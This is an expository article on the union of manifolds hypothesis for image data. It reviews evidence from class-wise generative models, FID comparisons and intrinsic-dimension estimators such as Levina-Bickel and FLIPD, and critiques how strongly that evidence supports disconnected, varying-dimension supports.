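# The union of manifolds hypothesis for image data

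## What the hypothesis claims

The union of manifolds hypothesis is that the images in a collection lie on several separate low-dimensional surfaces, which differ in dimension. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested it on six well-known collections. Their motivating example is handwriting. A handwritten 1 is little more than a stroke, which can vary in length, thickness and slant. An 8 has two loops, and a writer can widen, flatten or tilt each of them. There is no reason to expect the two digits to have the same number of factors of variation (independent ways in which one example can differ from another), although the older manifold hypothesis, taken literally, implies that they do.

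### Dimension, support and connected pieces

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel, takes 3,072. This count is the ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data can vary, and it may be far smaller. For example, every point on a circle in the plane has two coordinates, but the angle alone determines its position, so the circle has ambient dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1.

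A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near each of its points. A circle is a manifold because any short enough arc is nearly a straight line. The surface of a ball is also a manifold because it looks like a plane up close.

Brown and colleagues built a toy dataset in the plane whose support is not a manifold. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all its probability. Half of the points fall inside a square and the other half along a wavy curve some distance away, so the support consists of the square and the curve together. These are its two connected components, the largest pieces that cannot be split into two separated parts. The ambient dimension is 2 throughout, but a point in the square can move in two independent directions and a point on the curve in only one. The support is not a manifold because it looks like a plane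 in one place and like a line in another.

The dimension at a single point has an exact definition, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use under the name of pointwise dimension. Write $\mu(B(x,r))$ for the probability inside a ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$. Then

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

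Halving the radius of a small ball leaves about half of its probability if the ball is centred on the curve, and about a quarter if it is inside the square. In $d$ dimensions the factor is $2^{-d}$, and the limit gives $d$.

### The manifold hypothesis and why people believed it

In its plain form, the manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data such as images lie on or near a single manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far below the ambient one. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain the intuition in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Filling a grid of pixels with random values produces static, and one could repeat this indefinitely without producing a photograph, so natural images must occupy a vanishingly small part of the space. That part also seems smooth, because a slight deformation of a natural image is still a natural image.

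A stronger reason to think that images have few intrinsic dimensions is that neural networks learn to classify them from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class. A cube in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, so taking even one measurement per corner is infeasible when $d$ is 784. But learning theorists had shown that the number of examples needed to learn a manifold, or the boundary between two classes on it, grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the ambient dimension. A low intrinsic dimension would therefore explain how the networks can learn from so few images.

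Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, checked this with pictures whose dimension they controlled. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and held some of the numbers at zero, so that the intrinsic dimension was at most the count of numbers left free. As they raised that count from 16 to 128, a classifier needed more examples to tell two breeds of dog apart with a given accuracy. When they kept all 128 numbers free and varied the picture size from 16 to 256 pixels a side, the number of examples needed hardly changed.

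They also estimated the dimension of real collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. SVHN consists of colour photographs of the digits in house numbers. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in a hundred narrower classes. ImageNet, much the largest, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (Brown and colleagues' sixth collection, FMNIST or Fashion-MNIST, has the format of MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. Pope and colleagues did not measure it.) The estimator works from the distances between an image and its $k$ nearest neighbours, and the choice of $k$ affects the answer:

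| Collection | Ambient dimension | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Most of the estimates roughly double between the smallest $k$ and the largest, so they are only approximate. But each is at least sixty times smaller than the ambient dimension, and the order of the collections is the same in every column. This is good evidence that images have some low-dimensional structure. The estimates can't show whether that structure is a single manifold, because the method combines the estimates from all the images in a collection into one number, whatever the shape of the data.

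How much the difference in dimension between images of a 1 and images of an 8 matters depends on how strictly "manifold" is defined. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine learning researchers use the term loosely, for spaces that may not have a consistent local dimension. Under that loose definition, both digits can lie on the same manifold. However, the theorems about the difficulty of learning concern manifolds in the strict sense, whose dimension is the same everywhere.

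### The formal statement

Let $\mathbb{P}^*$ be the distribution from which the images come. Brown and colleagues' hypothesis is that

$$\operatorname{supp}(\mathbb{P}^*) = \bigsqcup_{\ell=1}^{L} \operatorname{cl}(\mathcal{M}_\ell),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_L$ are connected manifolds of dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_L$, the operator $\operatorname{cl}$ denotes closure, and the square cup denotes a union of sets that have no point in common.

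The hypothesis uses closures because a support is closed by definition, while a manifold need not be. The square in the toy dataset looks like a plane around each interior point but like half a plane along its edge, so strictly only the interior is a manifold, and taking the closure adds the edge back. The closures must not share any points, even on their boundaries, so each is a connected component of the support. Each also has a single dimension, although in real data the dimension might vary within a component as well as between components.

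The union of manifolds hypothesis contradicts the older manifold hypothesis only if the manifolds differ in dimension. A manifold does not have to be connected. Two circles that do not touch form a one-dimensional manifold, because every point of either has a neighbourhood that looks like a line. If $d_1, \dots, d_L$ are all equal, then, the union is itself a manifold (edges aside) and the older hypothesis still holds. Schulte and Rügamer contrast several disconnected manifolds with a single one, as the name suggests, and add that the separate manifolds may have different dimensions. Without that addition, the union hypothesis would contradict only the narrower assumption, which researchers often leave unstated, that the manifold is connected.

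### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea that each object class has its own manifold is older than the name "union of manifolds". *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists general assumptions about the world that could help a learning program. One is the manifold hypothesis. Another is "natural clustering", the assumption that different object classes lie on separate manifolds, so that a straight line between examples of two classes generally crosses a region where data are scarce. The entry on natural clustering does not cover the manifolds' dimensions.

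Clustering researchers did consider dimension, though they first worked with flat surfaces. In subspace clustering, the data lie on several lines, planes or higher-dimensional flats. Vidal's *Introduction to Subspace Clustering* defines the task as finding the number of subspaces, the dimension and a basis of each, and which points belong to which. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) expresses each point as a combination of a few others. A sufficiently sparse combination tends to use points from the same subspace, so linking each point to the ones in its combination gives a graph that a standard algorithm can divide into groups. *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011) assumes that the data lie on a union of subspaces $S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_L$ with unknown dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_L$. This is very nearly Brown and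 colleagues' formula without the curvature, except that linear subspaces all pass through the origin and so always meet. *Sparse Manifold Clustering and Embedding* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) extends the approach to curved manifolds and also estimates each one's dimension.

Haro, Randall and Sapiro (2006) came still closer to the hypothesis in *Stratification Learning*, objecting that nearly all existing methods assumed a single manifold. On an $m$-dimensional manifold, the number of data points within a small distance $R$ of a given point grows as $R^m$. Haro and colleagues modeled these counts as draws from a mixture of Poisson distributions, each with its own dimension and density, and fitted the mixture and every point's membership together. They tried the method on the ones and twos of MNIST without labels. It found one group of dimension 8.5, which contained 93% of the ones, and another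 of dimension 12.8, which contained all of the twos. An ordinary estimator gave 9.13 for the ones alone, 13.02 for the twos alone and 11.26 for the two digits mixed. The last figure describes neither digit, and any single estimate for a whole collection may likewise describe none of its parts.

Hein and Audibert (2005) had already estimated the dimension of each of the ten MNIST digits separately in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, eighteen years before the ICLR paper. They first tested their estimator on artificial 1s with up to five controlled kinds of variation, and it returned the right dimension in three cases out of four. On the real digits, its estimates ranged from 8 dimensions for the digit 1 to 14 for the digits 3 and 8, with 10 for the digit 7 and 13 for the digit 2. The estimate for the digit 1 agrees fairly well with the range of 8 to 11 that *A Survey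 and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives as accepted, although the eight estimators compared there return anything from about 8 to 85 on the same images.

Earlier researchers had already observed that a 1 has fewer factors of variation than an 8. Brown and colleagues turned such scattered observations into an explicit hypothesis about image data and extended the measurements from digits to photographs, up to the thousand classes of ImageNet. They also treated whether the manifolds are disjoint as a separate question. Haro and colleagues had sorted points by dimension and density, which cannot show whether the groups touch. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) uses stratified spaces, which are unions of manifolds that may differ in dimension and cross one another, whereas Brown and colleagues make the stronger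 requirement that the manifolds be disjoint.

The claim became narrower and better supported as the paper was revised. The abstract of the July 2022 preprint, titled *The Union of Manifolds Hypothesis and its Implications for Deep Generative Modelling*, was about "data" in general and reported verifying only that intrinsic dimension varies. The title of the 2023 ICLR version began with "Verifying" and ended with "for Image Data", and its abstract also reported that the observed data lie on a disconnected set.

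### Generative models and the two parts of a test

Researchers can estimate dimension directly from the images. Brown and colleagues looked for separate pieces using generative models, which learn from a collection of images how to produce new ones. Many of these are pushforward models, which make a sample by passing random noise through a neural network.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder that compresses an image into a short code together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training raises a lower bound on the likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to the training images. It also keeps the codes close to Gaussian noise, so that the decoder can later turn fresh noise into new images. A Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) has the same two parts but is trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to move the model's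 probability onto that of the data. A normalizing flow sends noise through a chain of invertible steps, so the likelihood can be computed exactly, but the noise must have as many dimensions as the output. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and generates new images by starting from pure noise.

The usual score for the results is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers feed real and generated images to Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the activations in one of its late layers. With $\mu_r, \Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the activations on real images and $\mu_g, \Sigma_g$ for those on generated ones,

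$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower score is better, and zero means that the two means are equal and the two covariances are equal. The score measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, so it gives only indirect evidence about the shape of the support.

To support the hypothesis, a test has to show that the support of the data distribution consists of separate pieces and that at least two of them differ in dimension. If all the pieces had the same dimension, the data would still be consistent with the old manifold hypothesis. Differences in dimension without separation would suggest a stratified space, whose parts touch.

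## Testing whether the images fall into separate pieces

Nobody can inspect the support of an image distribution directly. A dataset is a finite set of separate points, so it cannot show whether the gaps between classes would fill in with unlimited images. Brown and colleagues therefore used an indirect test in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. They proved that an ordinary pushforward model cannot reproduce a support with several separate pieces, then checked whether models without this limitation did better on real images.

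### Why one network produces one piece

Let $\mathbb{P}_Z$ be the distribution of a pushforward model's noise $Z$, let $G$ be its network, which is a continuous function, and write $G_\#\mathbb{P}_Z$ for the distribution of the outputs $G(Z)$. Proposition 1 states that if $\operatorname{supp}(\mathbb{P}_Z)$ is connected and has probability 1, then $\operatorname{supp}(G_\#\mathbb{P}_Z)$ is also connected. (The condition about probability 1 fails only in contrived cases, and never in ordinary Euclidean space.)

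A continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets, so the result may look immediate. But the support of the outputs need not equal the image of the support of the noise. For example, if $Z$ is Gaussian and $G(z) = \arctan z$, the image is an interval without its endpoints, whereas the support is closed and includes them. The proof therefore has to establish that

$$\operatorname{supp}(G_\#\mathbb{P}_Z) = \operatorname{cl}\big(G(\operatorname{supp}(\mathbb{P}_Z))\big).$$

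Let $C$ be any closed set that contains all the output probability. Because $G$ is continuous, the noise values that $G$ maps into $C$ form a closed set. This set has probability 1, so it contains $\operatorname{supp}(\mathbb{P}_Z)$, and $C$ therefore contains the image $G(\operatorname{supp}(\mathbb{P}_Z))$. The support of the outputs is the intersection of all such $C$, so it also contains the image and, being closed, the closure of the image. Conversely, the closure of the image is a closed set with probability 1, so it contains the support. The two sets are therefore equal. Since the image is connected, its closure is too, and so the support of the outputs is connected.

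Gaussian noise has connected support because its density is positive everywhere. The proposition also applies to a popular remedy for clustered data, which is to draw the noise from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each expected cluster. The density between two of the Gaussians may be tiny, but it is never zero, so the support is still the whole space, which is connected.

*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2020) had proved a similar result in a narrower setting. If the data lie on disjoint closed sets, a continuous network that receives Gaussian noise must produce some images outside all of them. One remedy is to discard the noise values that lead to such images, but this requires knowing which values those are. Luzi and colleagues instead trained a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each class. A GAN pairs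 an image generator with a second network trained to tell the generator's output from real images.

### One model per class

Brown and colleagues conjectured that class labels roughly identify the connected components. Their reason was that one can probably deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 through images that are all 2s, whereas deforming a 2 into an 8 would probably pass through images that are neither.

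To test this, they split a collection $\mathcal{D}$ into its classes $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_L$ and trained one pushforward model on each. To generate an image, they picked a class with probability proportional to its size and ran its model. They call the set of models a disconnected deep generative model. Each network still produces a connected piece, but the pieces no longer have to touch. On the toy dataset of a square and a curve, a single VAE failed to separate the two, while a pair of VAEs with the same total compute recovered both.

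The budgets are equal because each class model sees fewer images. Suppose that the single model takes $T$ training steps to go through the collection once and goes through it $N$ times, for $TN$ steps in total. A class with $|\mathcal{D}_\ell|$ images needs only the fraction $|\mathcal{D}_\ell|/|\mathcal{D}|$ of those steps, so the class models together need

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{|\mathcal{D}_\ell|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,TN = TN.$$

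On CIFAR-10, for instance, each of the ten models takes a tenth of the steps. All the networks have the same architecture, so each step takes the same amount of computation in both cases. Only one network has to be in memory at a time.

However, ten networks have ten times as many parameters as one, and the extra capacity might improve the images whatever the shape of the data. As a control, Brown and colleagues also trained separate models on groups formed with random labels. This keeps the extra parameters, but each group mixes all the classes. If the parameters alone caused an improvement, random groups should produce it too.

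### The results

The main experiments used Wasserstein autoencoders on five of the six collections, leaving out ImageNet. The table gives the FID for each (lower is better) as the mean and standard error of three runs.

| Collection | Single model | Random labels | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 ± 2.1 | 23.7 ± 2.8 | 13.5 ± 0.2 |
| FMNIST | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 61.1 ± 3.6 | 36.8 ± 1.4 |
| SVHN | 89.8 ± 12.2 | 77.6 ± 1.7 | 83.7 ± 15.2 |
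| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 ± 1.2 | 154.7 ± 0.5 | 133.3 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 ± 0.7 | 146.5 ± 3.2 | 209.9 ± 3.5 |

On MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, the class models beat the single model by more than the error bars, and the random-label models scored worse on average than the single model. Extra parameters therefore do not explain the gain on these datasets. On SVHN, random labels did at least as well as class labels, and the runs varied so much that the scores provide no real evidence either way.

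Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with variational autoencoders:

| Collection | Single model | Random labels | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 110.7 ± 1.7 | 155.4 ± 1.3 | 81.5 ± 0.7 |
| FMNIST | 100.1 ± 0.6 | 125.6 ± 0.6 | 87.7 ± 1.0 |
| SVHN | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 115.6 ± 0.7 | 86.4 ± 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 213.8 ± 1.3 | 232.3 ± 0.8 | 202.4 ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 198.4 ± 0.6 | 220.9 ± 0.8 | 203.3 ± 1.9 |

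These results are more consistent. Random labels made the images worse on all five collections, and class labels made them better on four, now including SVHN.

CIFAR-100 is the exception in both tables. Brown and colleagues suggest that its classes contain too few images to train on. This is plausible, since each class has only 500 training images and, under the equal-budget rule, each class model takes only a hundredth of the single model's steps. But if there were also a hundred random groups, each was just as small, and with Wasserstein autoencoders they scored 146.5, almost the same as the single model. In that case, small group size alone would not explain the class models' score of 209.9. Sorting the images into ten larger clusters without labels gave a better score than the single model with Wasserstein autoencoders (134.3) but a worse one with variational autoencoders (217.8), so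 that test is inconclusive.

Brown and colleagues also support their explanation with results from conditional models, which are single networks that receive the class label as an additional input. Such a model can produce separate pieces because noise and label together have a disconnected support, with one copy of the noise space for each label. They write that conditional Wasserstein autoencoders outperformed ordinary ones on CIFAR-100, which would suggest that the dataset's support is disconnected after all. But in their own table the conditional model did worse, scoring 206.0 ± 36.2 against 145.0 ± 0.7 for the ordinary one (lower is better). The conditional variational autoencoder also did worse than the ordinary one, with 203.0 against 198.4. So this argument fails, and the case for separate classes in CIFAR-100 is weak.

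Conditional models do strengthen the case on other collections. Conditional Wasserstein autoencoders scored 9.9 on MNIST, 36.7 on FMNIST and 142.9 on CIFAR-10, better than the single model each time, with only a few more parameters. Luzi and colleagues also found that a set of GANs outperformed a single GAN on CIFAR-10, even when they shrank the networks until the set had fewer parameters in total than the single GAN.

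### Does a better score mean a disconnected support?

Proposition 1 rules out an exact match between a connected model and a disconnected target, but not a very close one. Suppose the data lie on a line in two equally likely pieces, one ending at −1 and the other starting at 1. Suppose also that the network crosses this gap of width 2 as its standard Gaussian noise input goes from −0.01 to 0.01, which gives a slope of $2/0.02 = 100$. The density of the noise near zero is about 0.4, so the probability that a sample lands in the gap is about $0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$, or 80 samples in 10,000. If the model matches the data everywhere else, these samples will hardly affect FID. With a slope of 1,000, only about 8 samples in 10,000 would land in the gap.

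The proposition alone therefore can't explain why a single model scores noticeably worse. There must also be something that keeps trained networks from becoming steep enough. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, studied this limit. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For two equally likely pieces separated by a distance $w$, they proved that

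$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} \ge \int_0^{w/2K} \varphi(t)\,dt,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data assign to the same event. With $w = 2$, the error is at least 34% for $K = 1$, 4% for $K = 10$ and 0.4% for $K = 100$. The last figure is half of the 0.8% in the example, and Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

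They also found that training often fails to produce steep networks. They trained models on samples from two Gaussians on a line, moving the Gaussians further apart. The VAEs filled in the space between the peaks, while the GANs avoided it but lost parts of the target. At large separations, the Lipschitz constants of both were far below what an exact match requires. Common methods of stabilising GANs make this worse because they limit steepness. Diffusion models did much better, probably because they apply their network many times, so that moderate slopes multiply into a steep one. These findings support Brown and colleagues' case by showing that a gap in the data can cause difficulty for the kinds of model used in the test.

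But a gap does not have to be empty to cause that difficulty. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $m_1$ and $m_2$, Salmona and colleagues proved that a network that reproduces the mixture exactly must satisfy

$$K \ge \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert m_2 - m_1\rVert^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and the centres are 8 apart, $K$ must be at least $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. Yet the support of this mixture is the whole space, which is connected. A single model would be hard to fit, and training one model per peak would help, just as if the space between the peaks were empty. An improvement in FID is therefore equally compatible with separate classes and with classes connected by a region that contains few images.

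No finite collection of images could show with certainty whether the support is connected. If a bridge between two digits held a millionth of the probability, a random sample of 70,000 images, the size of MNIST, would miss it about 93% of the time. The bridge would still make the support connected, however little probability it held. A later survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, which shares four of the ICLR paper's five authors, describes the support of a distribution with several peaks as "numerically disconnected", even if it is strictly connected. The FID results are much better evidence for this weaker claim than for the exact one in the hypothesis.

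Training a separate model on each class could also improve FID without any sparse region between the classes. Images of one class vary less than images of ten, so each class model has an easier task. The random-label control can't exclude this explanation, because a random group is as varied as the whole collection. For example, a model trained on photographs of one turning head from a narrow range of angles would have less to learn than a model trained on every angle, even though the views form a continuous series. A more demanding control would divide a dataset known to be connected into groups of neighbouring images, train a model on each group, and measure how much FID improves.

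Holes are another possible cause. A circle is connected, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with a one-dimensional code has to cut it somewhere, which gives nearby points distant codes. Two autoencoders that each cover part of the circle avoid the problem. Using several networks can therefore improve the fit even when the set is connected.

Salmona and colleagues tested the separation more directly. They took one image of a 3 and one of a 7, made 10,000 noisy copies of each, and trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on these copies. They then trained the same kinds of model on all the real 3s and 7s in MNIST. All three seemed to do better on the real digits, and projecting the real digits onto a line showed no strongly separated peaks. They suggested that the real classes are less separated than the artificial ones. This does not show that 3s and 7s touch,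 because sets that are far apart in many dimensions can overlap when projected onto a line. They considered it an open problem whether natural images form separate modes. They also noted that pushforward models do well without labels on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, which may mean that the dataset has only one mode.

Brown and colleagues argue that a disconnected support is the "simplest explanation" for an improvement under an equal budget, though they do not claim that their test proves it. This explanation is simple and correctly predicts that class labels help where random labels do not. However, low density between the classes would produce the same result, and it is a weaker assumption because the probability there need not be exactly zero.

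They also say that the classes only approximate the components, and that 1s and 7s might belong to the same one. Luzi and colleagues had already argued that these two classes are not disjoint, because some of their images look alike. Such an overlap would not refute the hypothesis, which requires more than one component but not one for every class. But it limits what the scores can show, because FID compares whole collections and can't identify which classes are separate. Later researchers have relied more heavily on the match between classes and components. Schulte and Rügamer, in a summary they admit is simplified, describe images from different classes as having disconnected supports. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, keep the idea of separate components but deny that each has a single dimension. They also use the labelled classes to stand for the components.

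## Estimating the dimension of each class

Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class to find out whether the pieces also differ in dimension. They used the nearest-neighbour method that Pope and colleagues had applied to whole collections.

### From neighbour distances to a dimension

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published the estimator in 2004. If the data lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold and their density hardly changes near a point $x$, the number of data points within a distance $r$ of $x$ grows in proportion to $r^d$.

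Let $T_j(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. If the data near $x$ have dimension $d$, a randomly chosen one of the $k-1$ nearest neighbours lies within distance $u\,T_k(x)$ of $x$ with probability $u^d$, for $u$ between 0 and 1. About half of these neighbours are therefore within $0.5\,T_k(x)$ on a curve and within $0.93\,T_k(x)$ in ten dimensions, so the distances become more nearly equal as the dimension increases.

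The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed distances most likely. The fraction $u$ has density $d\,u^{d-1}$, so the log-likelihood is

$$(k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_j(x)}{T_k(x)}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{1}{m_k(x)}, \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{j<k}\log\big(T_k(x)/T_j(x)\big)}{k-1}.$$

The estimate at a point is the inverse of its mean log-ratio $m_k(x)$. Schulte and Rügamer show that it converges to the pointwise dimension as the number of data points grows, if $k$ also grows but more slowly.

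A single point gives an unreliable answer, so Levina and Bickel averaged $1/m_k$ over all points. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005 to average $m_k$ first and invert afterwards:

$$\hat d_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_k(x_i)\right)^{-1}.$$

Inverting each $m_k$ before averaging exaggerates chance variation, because a point whose $m_k$ happens to be close to zero gets a very large estimate. Under the ideal model, the average of the inverses is twice the true dimension for $k=3$ and 6% too high for $k=20$. Brown and colleagues, like Pope and colleagues, used MacKay and Ghahramani's version.

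If the points differ in dimension, however, this average biases the estimate towards the lower dimensions. For example, two points with mean log-ratios of 0.5 and 0.1 correspond to 2 and 10 dimensions. The average log-ratio is 0.3, so the pooled estimate is 3.3, well below the midpoint of 6. Brown and colleagues obtained a similar result with BigGAN pictures of golden retrievers. They generated 64,000 pictures with all 120 of the network's random inputs free to vary, and another 64,000 with all but one input held at zero. The estimates were 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two combined.

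### The results class by class

Brown and colleagues applied the formula to every class in the six collections, for several values of $k$. In five collections, the estimates varied widely between classes. The pattern was similar for each $k$, though ImageNet's estimates shifted somewhat more than the others. Hein and Audibert's earlier estimates for the MNIST digits indicate how large the differences between classes can be.

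SVHN was the exception, as its classes had similar estimated dimensions. This is probably because its images are cropped from street photographs. Lighting, paint and background vary in the same way whatever the digit, and may account for most of the variation. The SVHN results alone are no reason to reject the assumption that all classes have the same dimension.

To check whether the differences between classes were due to chance, they drew 1,000 images at random from each class (300 for CIFAR-100, whose classes are smaller), estimated the dimension with $k=10$, and repeated this until they had 11 estimates per class. They sampled without replacement because a duplicate image would have a nearest neighbour at distance zero. In every collection except SVHN, the estimates varied far more between classes than between samples of the same class.

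This check is convincing for MNIST, where 1,000 images are about a sixth of a class. It is weaker for CIFAR-100, because two samples of 300 from the same 500 images share 180 on average. It is weakest for ImageNet, whose classes have little more than 1,000 images each, so the samples are nearly identical. The check also shows that differences in class size cannot explain the differences in the estimates, because within each collection the samples had the same number of images from every class.

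### Bias and noise

Resampling measures random error but can't reveal an error that is the same every time. Schulte and Rügamer looked for such errors by drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension and estimating the dimension from them. The estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew sharply with the true dimension. Changing $k$ did not remove the shortfall, and the dimension of the surrounding space made little difference.

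This happens because points in high dimensions have no close neighbours. With 5,000 points in a ball of radius 1, the 20 nearest neighbours of the centre are 0.4% of the data. They lie within a radius of about 0.06 in two dimensions and about 0.9 in 50 dimensions. For most other points in the 50-dimensional ball, the neighbourhood extends past the edge, where there are no data, so the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows more slowly than $r^d$.

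Schulte and Rügamer did not test whether this bias undermines the comparison between classes, so the following is an inference. If two classes have equally many images and similar shapes, and a higher true dimension still gives a higher estimate, then the bias reduces the gap between their estimates without reversing their order. The true differences would then be larger than the estimated ones, which would strengthen the case that dimension varies between classes.

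However, a higher estimate does not always mean a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer showed this with neural network layers. A typical layer can stretch distances by at most some factor $L$, so it sends a ball of radius $\rho$ into a ball of radius $L\rho$. The larger ball therefore contains at least as much probability after the layer as the smaller one did before it. As $\rho$ shrinks, the constant $L$ stops mattering in the formula for pointwise dimension, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet when they used TwoNN, a version of the Levina-Bickel estimator with $k=2$, to track the dimension of seven ImageNet classes separately through a trained network, with 500 images of each, the estimates rose in the early layers.

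Comparing classes is less demanding than comparing layers, because all the images stay in the same pixel space and nothing stretches them. But two classes of equal dimension could get different estimates if some of their factors of variation barely change the pixels. For example, if 5,000 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001, the twentieth neighbour of a typical point is about 0.002 away. That is twenty times the width, so the estimate will be close to 1 even though the strip is two-dimensional. Brown and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that classes differ in the number of factors visible at the distance between neighbouring images, but weaker evidence about dimension in the strict sense, which depends on arbitrarily small distances.

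Noise causes the opposite error. Martinez and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a circle and a sphere that cross, and placed them in a space of 50 dimensions. Without noise, the Levina-Bickel estimator gave the right dimension for 84% of the points. After they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate, it no longer assigned any point a dimension of 1, 2 or 3. Over 50 coordinates, this noise moves a typical point by $0.05\sqrt{50} \approx 0.35$, which is about a third of the sphere's radius of 1 and far more than the distance between neighbours on the circle, so at that scale the data spread in every direction of the surrounding space.

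Noise can also hide real differences between classes. In a second test, Martinez and colleagues used four separate manifolds of dimensions 1, 2, 4 and 7 with the same noise. The estimator gave the correct dimension for only 20% of the points and assigned 7 dimensions to 245 of the 2,000 points on the two-dimensional surface. Photographs contain noise from camera sensors and compression, which may raise their estimates, while the bias may lower them. Estimates can be too high even for computer-generated images. The BigGAN images with one free input have at most one dimension, but their estimate was 3.

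### Estimates from diffusion models

Some methods estimate dimension with generative models instead of nearest neighbours. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these, FLIPD, which uses the way probability density changes as noise is added. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ spreads the data in the $D-d$ directions off the manifold, where $D$ is the ambient dimension and $d$ is the manifold's dimension. For small $\sigma$, the density at a point on the manifold is therefore roughly proportional to $\sigma^{-(D-d)}$, so log density plotted against $\log\sigma$ has a slope of roughly $d-D$.

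An earlier method, LIDL, measured this slope by training a separate normalizing flow at each of several noise levels. A diffusion model already covers all noise levels, because it learns the score $s$, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. Kamkari and colleagues showed that the slope can be computed from the score. For a diffusion model that only adds noise and does not rescale the image, the estimate is

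$$\hat d(x) = D + \sigma^2\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x) + \lVert s(x)\rVert^2\right).$$

On a flat manifold with uniform density, the score at $x$ is zero and its derivative is $-1/\sigma^2$ in each of the $D-d$ directions off the manifold. The bracket therefore equals $-(D-d)/\sigma^2$, so the formula gives $d$.

FLIPD beat the existing methods on artificial data when the diffusion model was a fully connected network, and it was fast enough to handle large images with the image generator Stable Diffusion. But on natural images, the estimates changed with the network's architecture. The dimension of the data cannot depend on the network, so at least some of these estimates must be wrong. With either architecture, the estimates still correlated with the image's compressed PNG file size, so Kamkari and colleagues recommend them as a measure of relative complexity.

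Martinez and colleagues tested a related method in 2026. They add a little noise to a data point many times and collect the score at each noisy copy. These vectors point back towards the manifold, so together they span the directions that lead off it. Subtracting the number of these directions from $D$ gives the manifold's dimension. On the circle and sphere with noise of 0.05, where the Levina-Bickel estimator had failed completely, the method was right for about 90% of the points. On the four manifolds it was right for 86%.

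These figures depend on the amount of noise in the copies, which the user has to choose. Across the noise levels that Martinez and colleagues tried, accuracy on the noisy circle and sphere ranged from 71% to 91%, and the 86% was the best of several results. Someone with real photographs can't choose the noise level by comparing accuracy, because they don't know the true dimension. The diffusion method is also not always better than local principal component analysis, a much older technique that fits a flat surface to each neighbourhood. On the circle and sphere without noise, the older technique was right for 99% of the points, compared with at most 95% for the diffusion method.

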